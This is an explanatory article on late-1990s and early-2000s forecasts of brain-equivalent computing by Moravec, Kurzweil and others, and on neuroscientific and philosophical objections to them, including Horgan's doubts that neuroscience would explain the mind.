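# Neuroscientific doubts about brain-equivalent computers and brain emulation around 2000

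## What was predicted around 2000, and the brain science behind the dispute

In the late 1990s several engineers and inventors predicted that computers would match the human brain within a few decades. The best known were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and entrepreneur. Both estimated how much computing the brain does, then extrapolated past growth in computer speed to find when computers would match it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines of the required power in the 2020s. Kurzweil, in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expected the hardware by about 2020 and predicted that people would eventually scan their own brains and run the result on a computer.

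Critics answered that the forecasters had measured the brain wrongly. They said that a single nerve cell, or neuron, does more than the estimates assumed, and that much of what a brain does is chemical and has no counterpart in a chip. Other critics objected that nobody knew how brain tissue produces thought, so even a fast enough computer would have no suitable program to run.

### Four predictions

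People on both sides slid between predictions that have surprisingly little to do with one another. There were at least four:

- Computers will reach brain-equivalent computation, the number of operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. This concerns hardware only.
- Engineers will achieve brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by modelling its parts and their connections.
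- Researchers will succeed in reverse engineering the brain. They will find out how brain regions process information and build machines on those principles, without copying any one brain.
- Machines will become intelligent by a route that owes nothing to the brain.

An objection can rule out one of these without affecting another. Hormones, for example, change how neurons respond, so an emulation of a particular person that left them out would probably behave differently from that person. For brain-equivalent computation, hormones matter only if imitating their effect takes a lot of extra computing. They do not matter for a chess program.

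Moravec's paper is mostly about hardware. He estimated about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and wrote that this was probably too little to simulate a real one. He was thinking of efficient programs that would do the work of a thousand neurons at a time. His favourite example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. He stressed that its builders had not designed it to think like a human. He did expect some help from biology. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), where Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others questioned him, he said that engineers could cheat by "occasionally peeking at the biological answers".

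Kurzweil claimed much more. The zoologist Thomas Ray, in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, quotes the most criticized passage of Kurzweil's 1999 book, which proposed to copy a brain "connection by connection, synapse by synapse, neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter". Kurzweil thought at one point that nobody would need to understand everything they copied, and at another that they would need to know which mechanisms carry the information. By July 2002, in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat*, an online discussion with readers, he was describing reverse engineering as understanding the brain's principles of operation. That is a different project from copying a brain, so refuting one does not refute the other. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil remarked that many observers accepted his hardware forecast and that the software was the controversial part.

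Some of the critics conceded a good deal. Ray accepted that computers would someday have the brain's raw power, but he doubted that they would perform as well as a brain and thought that any intelligence they developed would be alien to ours. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) is the fullest statement of the chemical objection, allowed that engineers might build intelligent computers "by other means", as IBM had done for chess. John Searle, also a philosopher, reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books and granted every forecast about computing power for the sake of argument. He objected that simulating a brain would not be enough to make a computer conscious. None of the four predictions requires consciousness, but Kurzweil's hope of surviving as software does.

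### From synapse to spike

Both sides used a round figure of about 100 billion neurons for the human brain. Each neuron has a cell body, a tree of fine input branches (the dendrites) and a single output fibre (the axon), which splits into many endings. A synapse is the junction where one of these endings meets another cell. A typical neuron takes input from more than a thousand others and sends output to thousands, which gives something like 100 trillion synapses in all.

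When neuron A excites neuron B, an electrical pulse called a spike runs down A's axon to the synapse. The spike is roughly a tenth of a volt and lasts about a millisecond. The change in voltage lets calcium into the tip of the axon, where it causes tiny packets to release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries the signal across the narrow gap between the cells. At excitatory synapses, the neurotransmitter is usually glutamate. Its molecules drift across and bind to receptors, which are proteins in the membrane of B's dendrite. Channels open, electrically charged atoms flow in, and the voltage inside that stretch of dendrite rises a little. Thagard, who took his figures from a cell-biology textbook, puts the delay at about half a millisecond and the response of a fast synapse at under two milliseconds.

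One such push typically raises the voltage at the cell body by less than a thousandth of a volt, and B needs a rise of perhaps fifteen thousandths to fire. Dozens of inputs therefore have to arrive close together and overcome inhibitory synapses, whose neurotransmitter (often GABA) holds the voltage down. The small voltages fade as they spread along the dendrites, and they add up near where the axon leaves the cell body. If the sum crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open in a chain reaction and B produces its own spike. That spike keeps its full strength down the axon because each stretch of membrane regenerates it.

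Spikes from a given neuron are all much alike, so whatever information they carry must lie in which neurons fire, how often, and exactly when. The rules by which patterns of spikes stand for information make up the neural code, and in 2000 neuroscientists knew only fragments of it. Thagard illustrates why timing could matter with two neurons observed over five moments, where 1 is a spike and 0 is silence. One produces 10101 and the other 11100. Both fire three times, so a model that records only the rate of firing would represent the two patterns identically.

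Modellers simplify this account to different degrees. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* traces the usual way of simulating a brain back to three pieces of work. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in the 1940s, reduced the neuron to a switch that turns on when its inputs pass a threshold. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote differential equations for the electrical currents that produce a spike. Wilfrid Rall modelled the branching shape of the dendrites, so that an input's effect depends on where it arrives. Rall's work led to the study of dendritic computation, the processing of signals in a neuron's input branches before they determine whether the cell fires. How much dendritic computation occurs is one of the main disagreements behind the estimates.

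The artificial neural networks of present-day AI descend from the McCulloch–Pitts switch, which somewhat blurs the line between reverse engineering the brain and taking nothing from it, though they borrow only a little. In *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb said that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". In the same article, Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, described AI as the discovery of "new routes to intelligence".

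The signaling described so far takes a few milliseconds and passes between two cells that touch or nearly touch, but brain chemistry also works more slowly and over longer distances. At slow synapses, the neurotransmitter starts a chemical reaction inside the receiving cell instead of opening a channel directly, and the electrical effect builds up and fades over seconds. A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as a hormone or peptide, that changes how neurons respond, often slowly and over a wide area. Some peptides act for hours or days. Hormones can also carry signals from the brain through the body and back. Neurons in the hypothalamus release a hormone that reaches the adrenal glands, which release their own hormones into the blood, and these return to the brain and alter the firing of other neurons.

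Biologists long regarded glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, as support that held neurons in place. By the late 1990s, experiments had shown that a substance from glial cells makes neurons release neurotransmitter more readily, and that waves of calcium spread from one glial cell to the next and affect the firing of nearby neurons. Thagard wrote that glial cells outnumber neurons by 10 to 50 to one, a textbook figure at the time. More recent counts put the two at roughly equal numbers, which weakens any argument based on the quantity of glia but doesn't affect the experimental findings.

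### Operations per second and powers of ten

Estimates of the brain's computing power run to fourteen or more zeros, so writers use powers of ten. A thousand is 10³, a million 10⁶, a billion 10⁹, and a trillion 10¹². Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, and a tenfold difference is called an order of magnitude.

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. He estimated the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil's estimate was 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, two hundred times as many. Writers today mostly use FLOP/s, floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) per second. These units do not convert exactly into one another. In the commentary on Moravec's paper, Sandberg complained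 that MIPS depend heavily on the test program and the design of the chip. Moravec replied that the standard tests usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is small compared with the two-hundredfold difference between his estimate and Kurzweil's.

Large errors in estimating the brain's complexity also matter less than one might expect if computers keep improving exponentially. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he supposed. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen, and a billionfold error by twenty-six.

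Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings and a billionfold increase about thirty. Thirty doublings in twenty-six years is one about every ten months, faster than the yearly doubling of computing power that Moravec reported for the late 1990s. If a doubling takes two years instead, making up for the billionfold error takes sixty years. Kurzweil therefore has a good answer to the charge that he had undercounted, as long as his growth rate holds. His answer does not address the charge that nobody knew what program to run, because that knowledge does not grow at the same rate as computing power.

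### Who objected, and when

The earliest objections to Moravec were that his estimate of the brain's computing power was too high rather than too low. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he first put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s, when the computers in AI laboratories ran at 10⁶. His figure seemed very pessimistic because his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that only ideas were missing. Moravec raised the estimate to 10¹³ in *Mind Children* (1988) and to 10¹⁴ in *Robot* ten years later.

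In the years between those two books, the U.S. Congress named the 1990s the "Decade of the Brain" in *Public Law 101-58* (1989), and in *Proclamation 6158* (1990) President George Bush invited the country to observe it. Their hopes were mostly medical, such as better treatment for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, stroke and addiction. But Congress also called for an effort to decipher "how individual neurons, by their collective action, give rise to human intelligence". As the decade closed, people asked how far that effort had got.

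Several of the main texts appeared in 1999. Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the science journalist John Horgan published *The Undiscovered Mind*, a book about the failure of neuroscience and related fields to explain the mind. In December, Anthony Bell's *Levels and loops* (1999), a paper in a Royal Society journal, discussed the future of AI and neuroscience in terms of loops, sets of variables that all affect one another. In April 2000 the Mail & Guardian published *Why the brain is not a computer* (2000), which included a short version of the chemical objection, that a machine will not be anything like a brain unless one can give it Prozac. The newspaper names the speaker only as Greenfield, almost certainly the Oxford neuroscientist Susan Greenfield.

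Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out his theory of exponential progress and of the singularity, a point at which technology changes too fast for unaided humans to follow. Later that year, in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he maintained that computers could already emulate a substantial cluster of neurons in great detail. *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a volume of critiques with Kurzweil's responses, appeared in 2002 and includes Ray's essay as a chapter. Thagard's paper followed in September.

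Bell and Greenfield studied brains for a living, but most of these critics did not. Ray was a zoologist known for his work on digital evolution, Thagard and Searle were philosophers, and Horgan and Rothstein wrote for the general public. Jay Richards, who edited *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, had a doctorate in philosophy and theology. In the ISCID discussion, he pressed Kurzweil on free will but did not discuss neurons.

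Most of the neuroscience came from people who were not arguing with the forecasters. Rothstein relied on the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman's remark that the brain is the most complex object in the universe, which contains no estimate of anything. Thagard had much stronger evidence, from textbooks of cell biology and neuroendocrinology and from laboratory papers on glial cells and on a molecule that helps neurons form synapses. Those sources are good authority for what the molecules do, but the inference about how much computing a machine would need is Thagard's own.

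## How forecasters estimated the computing power of the brain

A brain does not execute instructions, so forecasters could not measure its computing power in instructions per second. They estimated how many computer operations would roughly match a piece of nervous tissue, or an event inside it, and scaled that number up to the whole brain. A functional estimate, such as Moravec's, is based on how much computation the most efficient program would need to do the same job as a piece of tissue. A mechanistic estimate, such as Kurzweil's, multiplies the number of neurons or synapses by how many times each is active per second and by the number of operations assigned to each activation.

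### Moravec's argument from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suited Moravec because physiologists had a fair idea of what it does and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. It has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells send signals through intermediate layers to the ganglion cells, whose million or so axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell compares signals from a group of light receptors (half a dozen to several hundred, according to an article in Scientific American) and changes its firing when something changes in its small part of the scene.

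Moravec treated each axon as one edge or motion detector that delivers a result about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

- A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions.
- Ten rounds of these a second take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

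The first two steps are based on programs that people had written and run. The third is much less certain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Even the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's is uncertain. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. In 2000 he described it as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, for a ratio of about 50,000. Real human retinas are much larger in area, at around ten square centimetres. Using that area with his two thicknesses gives a ratio between 3,000 and 15,000, and his method then yields about 10¹³ or a little less.

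Moravec later explained that his lower figure in *Mind Children* came from multiplying by the number of neurons. He changed to volume for *Robot* because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. If 1,000 MIPS does the work of 100 million retinal neurons, each neuron accounts for ten instructions per second. His volume-based estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second comes to 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Scaling by volume therefore implies that a brain neuron does a hundred times the work of a retinal one.

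Sandberg, who later took a doctorate in computational neuroscience, objected to this in the commentary on Moravec's paper. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, when a smaller multiplier would make it too large. Moravec answered that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy, so he expected brains to maximize computation per unit of volume.

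Sandberg's other, better objection was that the retina is flat, highly optimized and rather uniform, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought that relying on the retina could make his estimate too high or too low. The retina may pack in more computation than ordinary brain tissue, because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin. But it also has to be transparent, and evolution may have found better designs for tissue without that constraint.

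A third commenter, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec was treating neurons as on/off switches. He said that if microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, turned out to compute, the estimate would have to rise by at least two orders of magnitude. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, replied that he saw no evidence that they did. Moravec gave a more general answer that applied to any hidden mechanism, which was that his estimate had never started from neurons. He argued that whatever happens inside retinal cells, known or unknown, has already had its effect by the time the signal leaves along the optic nerve, so a program that matches the output also reproduces the effect of those processes.

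This is a good answer, at least for the retina. To raise the functional estimate, one has to show that the retina's output contains more than Moravec thought, and physiologists have partly done so. They have identified dozens of types of ganglion cell, including some that respond to one direction of motion or to approaching objects. Such detections may well take more than 100 instructions. But the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the correction seems unlikely to reach many orders of magnitude.

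One of Moravec's two checks on the total used chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, though only at chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to so strange a problem with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But one three-hundredth is also plausible, and nobody had measured the fraction independently, so the match is weak support for his estimate.

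His second check concerned memory. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which lets them run through all of it in about a second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits the same ratio. Sandberg thought that a byte per synapse agreed with experience in modelling. But the match may be a coincidence. Moravec himself pointed out that computers have this ratio because people want machines that respond at human speed, and that video processors and data archives depart from it widely.

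His concession that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too little to simulate a neuron follows from these numbers. A neuron can produce up to 1,000 finely timed spikes in a second, so that rate allows one instruction per possible spike. With 100 trillion synapses in the brain, it also allows one instruction per synapse per second. A program that did the work of a thousand neurons at once, as he intended, would have a million instructions per second.

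Physiologists had found out what the retina's ganglion cells detect before anybody could write the 100 instructions, but nobody knew what the equivalent thousand-neuron assemblies did in most of the brain. Moravec's figure is therefore an estimate of the computing power a brain's work would require after someone had reverse engineered the brain or found other programs that do the same work.

### Counting synapses, spikes and energy

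In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, which gives 10¹⁴ connections. He allowed 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This method needs no theory of what any piece of tissue does. His total is 200 times Moravec's because Moravec's budget works out at one instruction per synapse per second.

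Two hundred a second is closer to the firing rate of a busy neuron than to the average rate. Ralph Merkle (1989), a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography, assumed a much lower rate of about ten impulses a second in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. He multiplied this by 10¹⁵ synapses to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. Mechanistic estimates can agree by accident. Merkle's total is within a factor of two of Kurzweil's only because he assumed ten times as many synapses and a rate twenty times lower.

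Merkle tried two other methods. One was Moravec's argument from the retina, with slightly different numbers. He assumed that a ganglion cell's output takes about 100 analogue additions and that the cell updates it 100 times a second, rather than ten as Moravec assumed. A million axons then represent 10¹⁰ additions per second. Merkle scaled this figure up by neuron count. Estimates in his sources ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² neurons for the whole brain, so he multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

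The remaining method, and the most original, was to calculate how much signalling the brain's energy supply can support. Many axons have a fatty sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. At each jump the membrane discharges and must recharge, like a capacitor, which stores ½CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage across it. Merkle put C at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads for one gap and the stretch of axon beside it, and V at 0.11 volts, so a jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain consumes about 25 watts, of which he allotted ten to useful signalling. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ one-millimetre jumps per second.

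To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the average distance between synapses. A person can recognize an image in about a tenth of a second. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in that time, and it travels about 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, and so 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

This last step is doubtful because it counts only successive synapses along a single path, whereas a single spike can activate thousands of synapses at about the same time. The energy argument limits the total distance that the brain's spikes can travel in a second, but it limits the number of synapse operations much less tightly than Merkle supposed.

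In his comment on Moravec, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of around 100 neurons, each column representing a single state. If every column connects to one per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links, and at 100 spikes a second they carry 10¹⁶ spikes per second. He assumed one instruction per spike, which he thought reasonable on dedicated hardware, and arrived at 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

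In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an even higher estimate of roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal. He kept Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the bottom of his range, reasoning that well-optimized software might need no more.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
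|---|---|---|
| Merkle | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle | Energy cost of spikes | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Merkle | Synapses × firing rate | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg | Links between columns × firing rate | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | Connections × calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom (upper figure) | Synapses × firing rate × bits | 10¹⁷ |

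The functional estimates are all at the low end of the table. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, which is near the middle. Thagard objected that a proper count should include chemical processing inside the cells and would be higher than any of these.

Merkle explained the pattern by the size of the operations being counted. A synapse operation is a very small event, and an analogue addition of the kind needed to detect an edge is more powerful, so the brain performs fewer of them. He estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. Moravec, in his reply to Sandberg, rejected counting neural events altogether. He wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," and argued that the same number of events can yield very different amounts of useful computation depending on how the circuit is organized.

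The final estimate depends on which task the forecaster picks. Moravec's extreme example was long arithmetic, in which a person uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. By that measure, the brain is equivalent to a computer running less than one instruction per second. Yet he estimated that if a surgeon could rewire the same brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outperform the early computers by a factor of a million. Moravec based his own estimate on vision, a sensible choice because much of the brain evolved to do it well. But nobody had a comparable program for language or planning, and his figure for the whole brain assumes that these need about as much computation per cubic centimetre as finding edges.

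### A hundred years of computer time for one retina

John K. Stevens, who had studied the retina's wiring, published an estimate for the retina that looks impossible to reconcile with Moravec's. In "Reverse Engineering the Brain", published in the computer magazine *Byte* in April 1985, he concluded, as quoted in Segal's *Biocomputation*, that a Cray, the best-known supercomputer of the period, would need at least 100 years to simulate what happens in the eye many times every second.

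*Eye of the Beholder* (1990), a creationist text that used Stevens's article to argue that the eye could not have evolved, quotes more of the reasoning. To simulate ten milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's activity, a computer would have to solve about 500 simultaneous nonlinear differential equations a hundred times, which would take at least several minutes on a Cray. The retina has ten million or more such cells. At five minutes each, ten million cells would take about 95 years, so the hundred years would cover roughly ten milliseconds of activity in one retina.

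Russell's *The CRAY-1 Computer System* places the Cray-1 among machines that perform 20 to 60 million floating-point operations a second. At 40 million, five minutes of computing is 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. That simulates only ten milliseconds of one cell, so simulating a full second takes about 10¹² operations for one cell and about 10¹⁹ for ten million cells. The total would be larger for a faster model of Cray. Moravec's figure for the retina was 10⁹ operations a second, which is lower by a factor of about ten billion.

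Yet both estimates can be right, because they describe the computation needed by different programs. Stevens was describing a program that calculates the voltages and currents throughout each cell, while Moravec was describing one that takes in an image and outputs the edges and movements that the retina would detect. The same gap exists for electronic circuits. A computer adds two numbers in one instruction, but a program that modelled the voltage in every transistor of the adding circuit would need an enormous number of instructions to get the same sum.

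Some of Stevens's total probably also comes from the mathematical method. Solving 500 simultaneous equations by a general-purpose procedure takes about 80 million operations. Doing this a hundred times takes 8 billion, or a little over three minutes on a Cray-1, which is consistent with his "several minutes". But a nerve cell branches like a tree, and each segment exchanges current only with the segments next to it. In programs that take advantage of this, the work is proportional to the number of segments, which can reduce it by a factor of a thousand or more. Simulating the retina would still take around a million times as much computation as doing its job.

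The relevant figure depends on the prediction. Someone who wants a robot to see can use Moravec's, but someone who wants to emulate a particular brain without knowing what its circuits compute may need a figure nearer to Stevens's. At 10¹² operations per second for each of 100 billion neurons, a brain would need 10²³ operations per second, a billion times Moravec's estimate. An emulation could need far fewer if most of the detail inside a cell makes no difference to the spikes it sends out.

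### What an underestimate costs in years

The forecasters had one reply that worked against almost any claim that their figure was too low. Suppose that the computing power one can buy for a fixed sum doubles every T years. If the brain turns out to need k times as many operations as expected, computers have to double log₂(k) more times, where log₂(k) is the number of doublings that multiply a quantity by k. The delay is therefore

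T × log₂(k) years.

Only the size of the error and the doubling time matter in the formula, not the original estimate or the speed of present computers. Kurzweil's answer to Rothstein relied on this reasoning, as did Moravec's when Hanson asked whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers had all the computers. Moravec said that giving each of them a hundred times the power would gain about seven years, since a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings and he assumed one a year. Hughes's microtubules, had they mattered, would have added the same seven years to the forecast.

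Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, a difference of about 7.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, using Kurzweil's estimate postpones a brain-equivalent computer by 7.6 years. The delay is about eleven and a half years if the doubling takes eighteen months, and about fifteen if it takes two years. Even the billionfold gap between Moravec's estimate and a brain simulated in Stevens's manner adds only sixty years at the two-year pace. This arithmetic was a strong reply in arguments about whether machines would ever match the brain.

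The result depends heavily on T, the time computers take to double in capacity, and the forecasters were more optimistic about T than about any other number. Moravec reported that capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s, and he saw hints that the interval would shrink further. He knew that engineers predicted the opposite, but answered that they had done the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips approached three micrometres, and that manufacturers had since overcome every obstacle the engineers listed. He expected components that exploit quantum interference to take over once ordinary transistors became too small.

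Progress continued, mostly with conventional transistors, but it slowed. By the 2010s, the amount of arithmetic a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power delays the projected arrival of a brain-equivalent computer by at least six or seven years, about twice the delay at the pace of the late 1990s.

A computer's rated operations per second can also overstate how much useful work it does. Moravec told Hanson that during a 1992 sabbatical he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. Brains pass data around on a huge scale, so a computer that matched a brain's operations per second could still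 move data too slowly.

The formula's more serious limitation is that it covers hardware but not programs, an objection Hanson raised with Moravec. Moravec's examples of AI improving in step with computer speed were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson said many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress there was limited by processing power, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. He questioned why progress on those problems should follow computer speed. Duch made a similar point about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but had achieved little.

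Moravec accepted that intelligence would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as fast machines, and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power. But he thought that in 1998 AI was held back by a lack of computing power. He pointed out that a mouse's brain is only about a thousandth the size of a human's, and that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that the computers AI researchers had used were a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. He argued that engineers could develop the software as evolution had produced intelligence, by trial and error in small steps, each useful in itself. This is a reason to think that the programs can be found, but it can't be used to predict when, because nobody knows how many trials it would take.

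### The dates

Moravec's forecasts changed along with the kind of machine he had in mind. In 1974, working from an estimate of 10¹² operations per second for the brain, he thought an Apollo-scale effort could connect a million of Intel's new microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) still held that a millionfold gap between computers and brains could close in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo project for AI and was allowing about twenty years for a supercomputer, provided people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories worked on theirs.

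In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In *Robot*, he expected a $1,000 computer to perform 10¹⁴ by about 2030. The second forecast required 100 times as much computing power per dollar, or about 6.6 more doublings. The date hardly moved because data from the 1990s had persuaded him that computing costs were falling faster than he had assumed.

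Moravec's 1998 paper also gave an earlier date for supercomputers, predicting that the largest, already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, would pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw little reason to tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. He argued that machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. He expected this to happen in the 2020s, with home computers reaching the necessary power before 2030.

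He reported that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Closing the remaining gap, a factor of 200,000, would take between seventeen and eighteen doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2016. A date of 2030 left him a margin, since it allows almost twenty-two months per doubling.

These hardware forecasts have done well. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second in 2005. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, also performs about 10¹⁴, but only on highly parallel arithmetic, so comparing it with Moravec's general-purpose instructions overstates its power. Moravec was wrong about the economics, because companies spent billions of dollars on computers for AI instead of waiting for $1,000 machines.

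Bostrom also estimated that supercomputers would reach his lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and his upper figure of 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Blue Gene/L reached the lower figure within the predicted period, and the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reached the upper figure in 2018.

Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers was less accurate. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 machine to match his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by about 2020, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he changed the date to 2023. Measured by ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the 2025 graphics card is about 200 times too slow, the same factor by which his estimate exceeds Moravec's. If performance doubles every two years, the delay formula puts a machine that matches his estimate about fifteen years later, around 2040.

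Some of the forecasters also predicted when work on the brain itself would be finished. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, a 1989 Xerox report, Merkle estimated that a complete analysis of the human brain's connections was only a few decades away. In the ISCID discussion of July 2002, Kurzweil said that reverse engineering the brain would be finished within thirty years, or by about 2032. The delay formula covers only hardware, so it cannot correct such dates.

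## John Horgan's case that neuroscience would not explain the mind

Merkle and Kurzweil both expected researchers to finish reverse engineering the brain within a few decades. The science journalist John Horgan thought that neuroscientists already had more findings than they could make sense of, and that each new finding made the brain harder to understand. If he was right, the forecasters had no basis for their dates.

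Horgan's *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) grew out of complaints about his previous book. In *The End of Science* (1996) he had claimed that physicists, cosmologists and evolutionary biologists had already made their greatest discoveries and would mostly fill in details. Neuroscientists replied that the brain's complexity had not stopped them and that their science was only beginning, according to Ann Finkbeiner's review of the later book, also titled *The Undiscovered Mind*, in The Wilson Quarterly. One leading neuroscientist berated Horgan, according to Salon's *The mysterious mind*. Horgan (1997) responded in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* with a few paragraphs that he later expanded into the 1999 book. He conceded that the mind was the most open frontier in science. He expected neuroscientists to match brain processes to mental functions in ever finer detail, which would help psychiatrists,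 but he doubted that this would produce a unified theory.

### From the explanatory gap to Humpty Dumpty

In *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan starts with Plato's account of Socrates in prison. Socrates mocked anyone who would explain why he was sitting there by describing how his muscles bent his limbs. He was there because he thought it right to accept his sentence. Horgan connects this with the "explanatory gap", the philosopher Joseph Levine's 1983 term for the failure of physiological theories to account for psychological phenomena.

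Levine was mainly concerned with consciousness. Heat is the motion of molecules, and physics can explain how that motion does everything that heat does. But if someone says that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, it remains unclear why that firing should feel like anything. Horgan extended Levine's term to cover perception, memory, reasoning, emotion and behaviour as well.

That change matters because Levine's puzzle about consciousness might remain even after a complete description of the brain, whereas a complete description of how the brain stores a telephone number would fully explain that ability. The only obstacle is that nobody has worked it out yet. Evidence that consciousness resists explanation is therefore not evidence that memory does, and engineers would need to understand memory, perception and reasoning, rather than consciousness, to build machines on the brain's principles.

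Horgan felt the gap most strongly in the laboratory of Patricia Goldman-Rakic, a Yale neuroscientist who studied working memory, which lets a person remember a number while dialling it. She trained macaque monkeys to stare at the centre of a screen while a light flashed near the edge, wait a few seconds after it went off, and then look at where it had been. Some neurons in the frontal cortex began firing when the light came on and kept firing after it went off. Goldman-Rakic told Horgan that the graph in front of him showed "the neurophysiology of cognition". When he admitted that he couldn't see how firing rates explained memory or free will, she replied that the gap was in his head.

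Horgan's colleague Timothy Beardsley, who had a doctorate in animal behaviour, had similar trouble writing about working memory for Scientific American. A reader complained afterwards that the research showed only where things happen in the brain, not how. The complaint isn't quite fair to Goldman-Rakic's experiment, which suggests a mechanism: the brain remembers a location by keeping particular cells active. The experiment leaves open what keeps those cells active and how other cells use the signal. A journalist's confusion might mean that the gap can't be bridged, or only that the explanation is unfinished.

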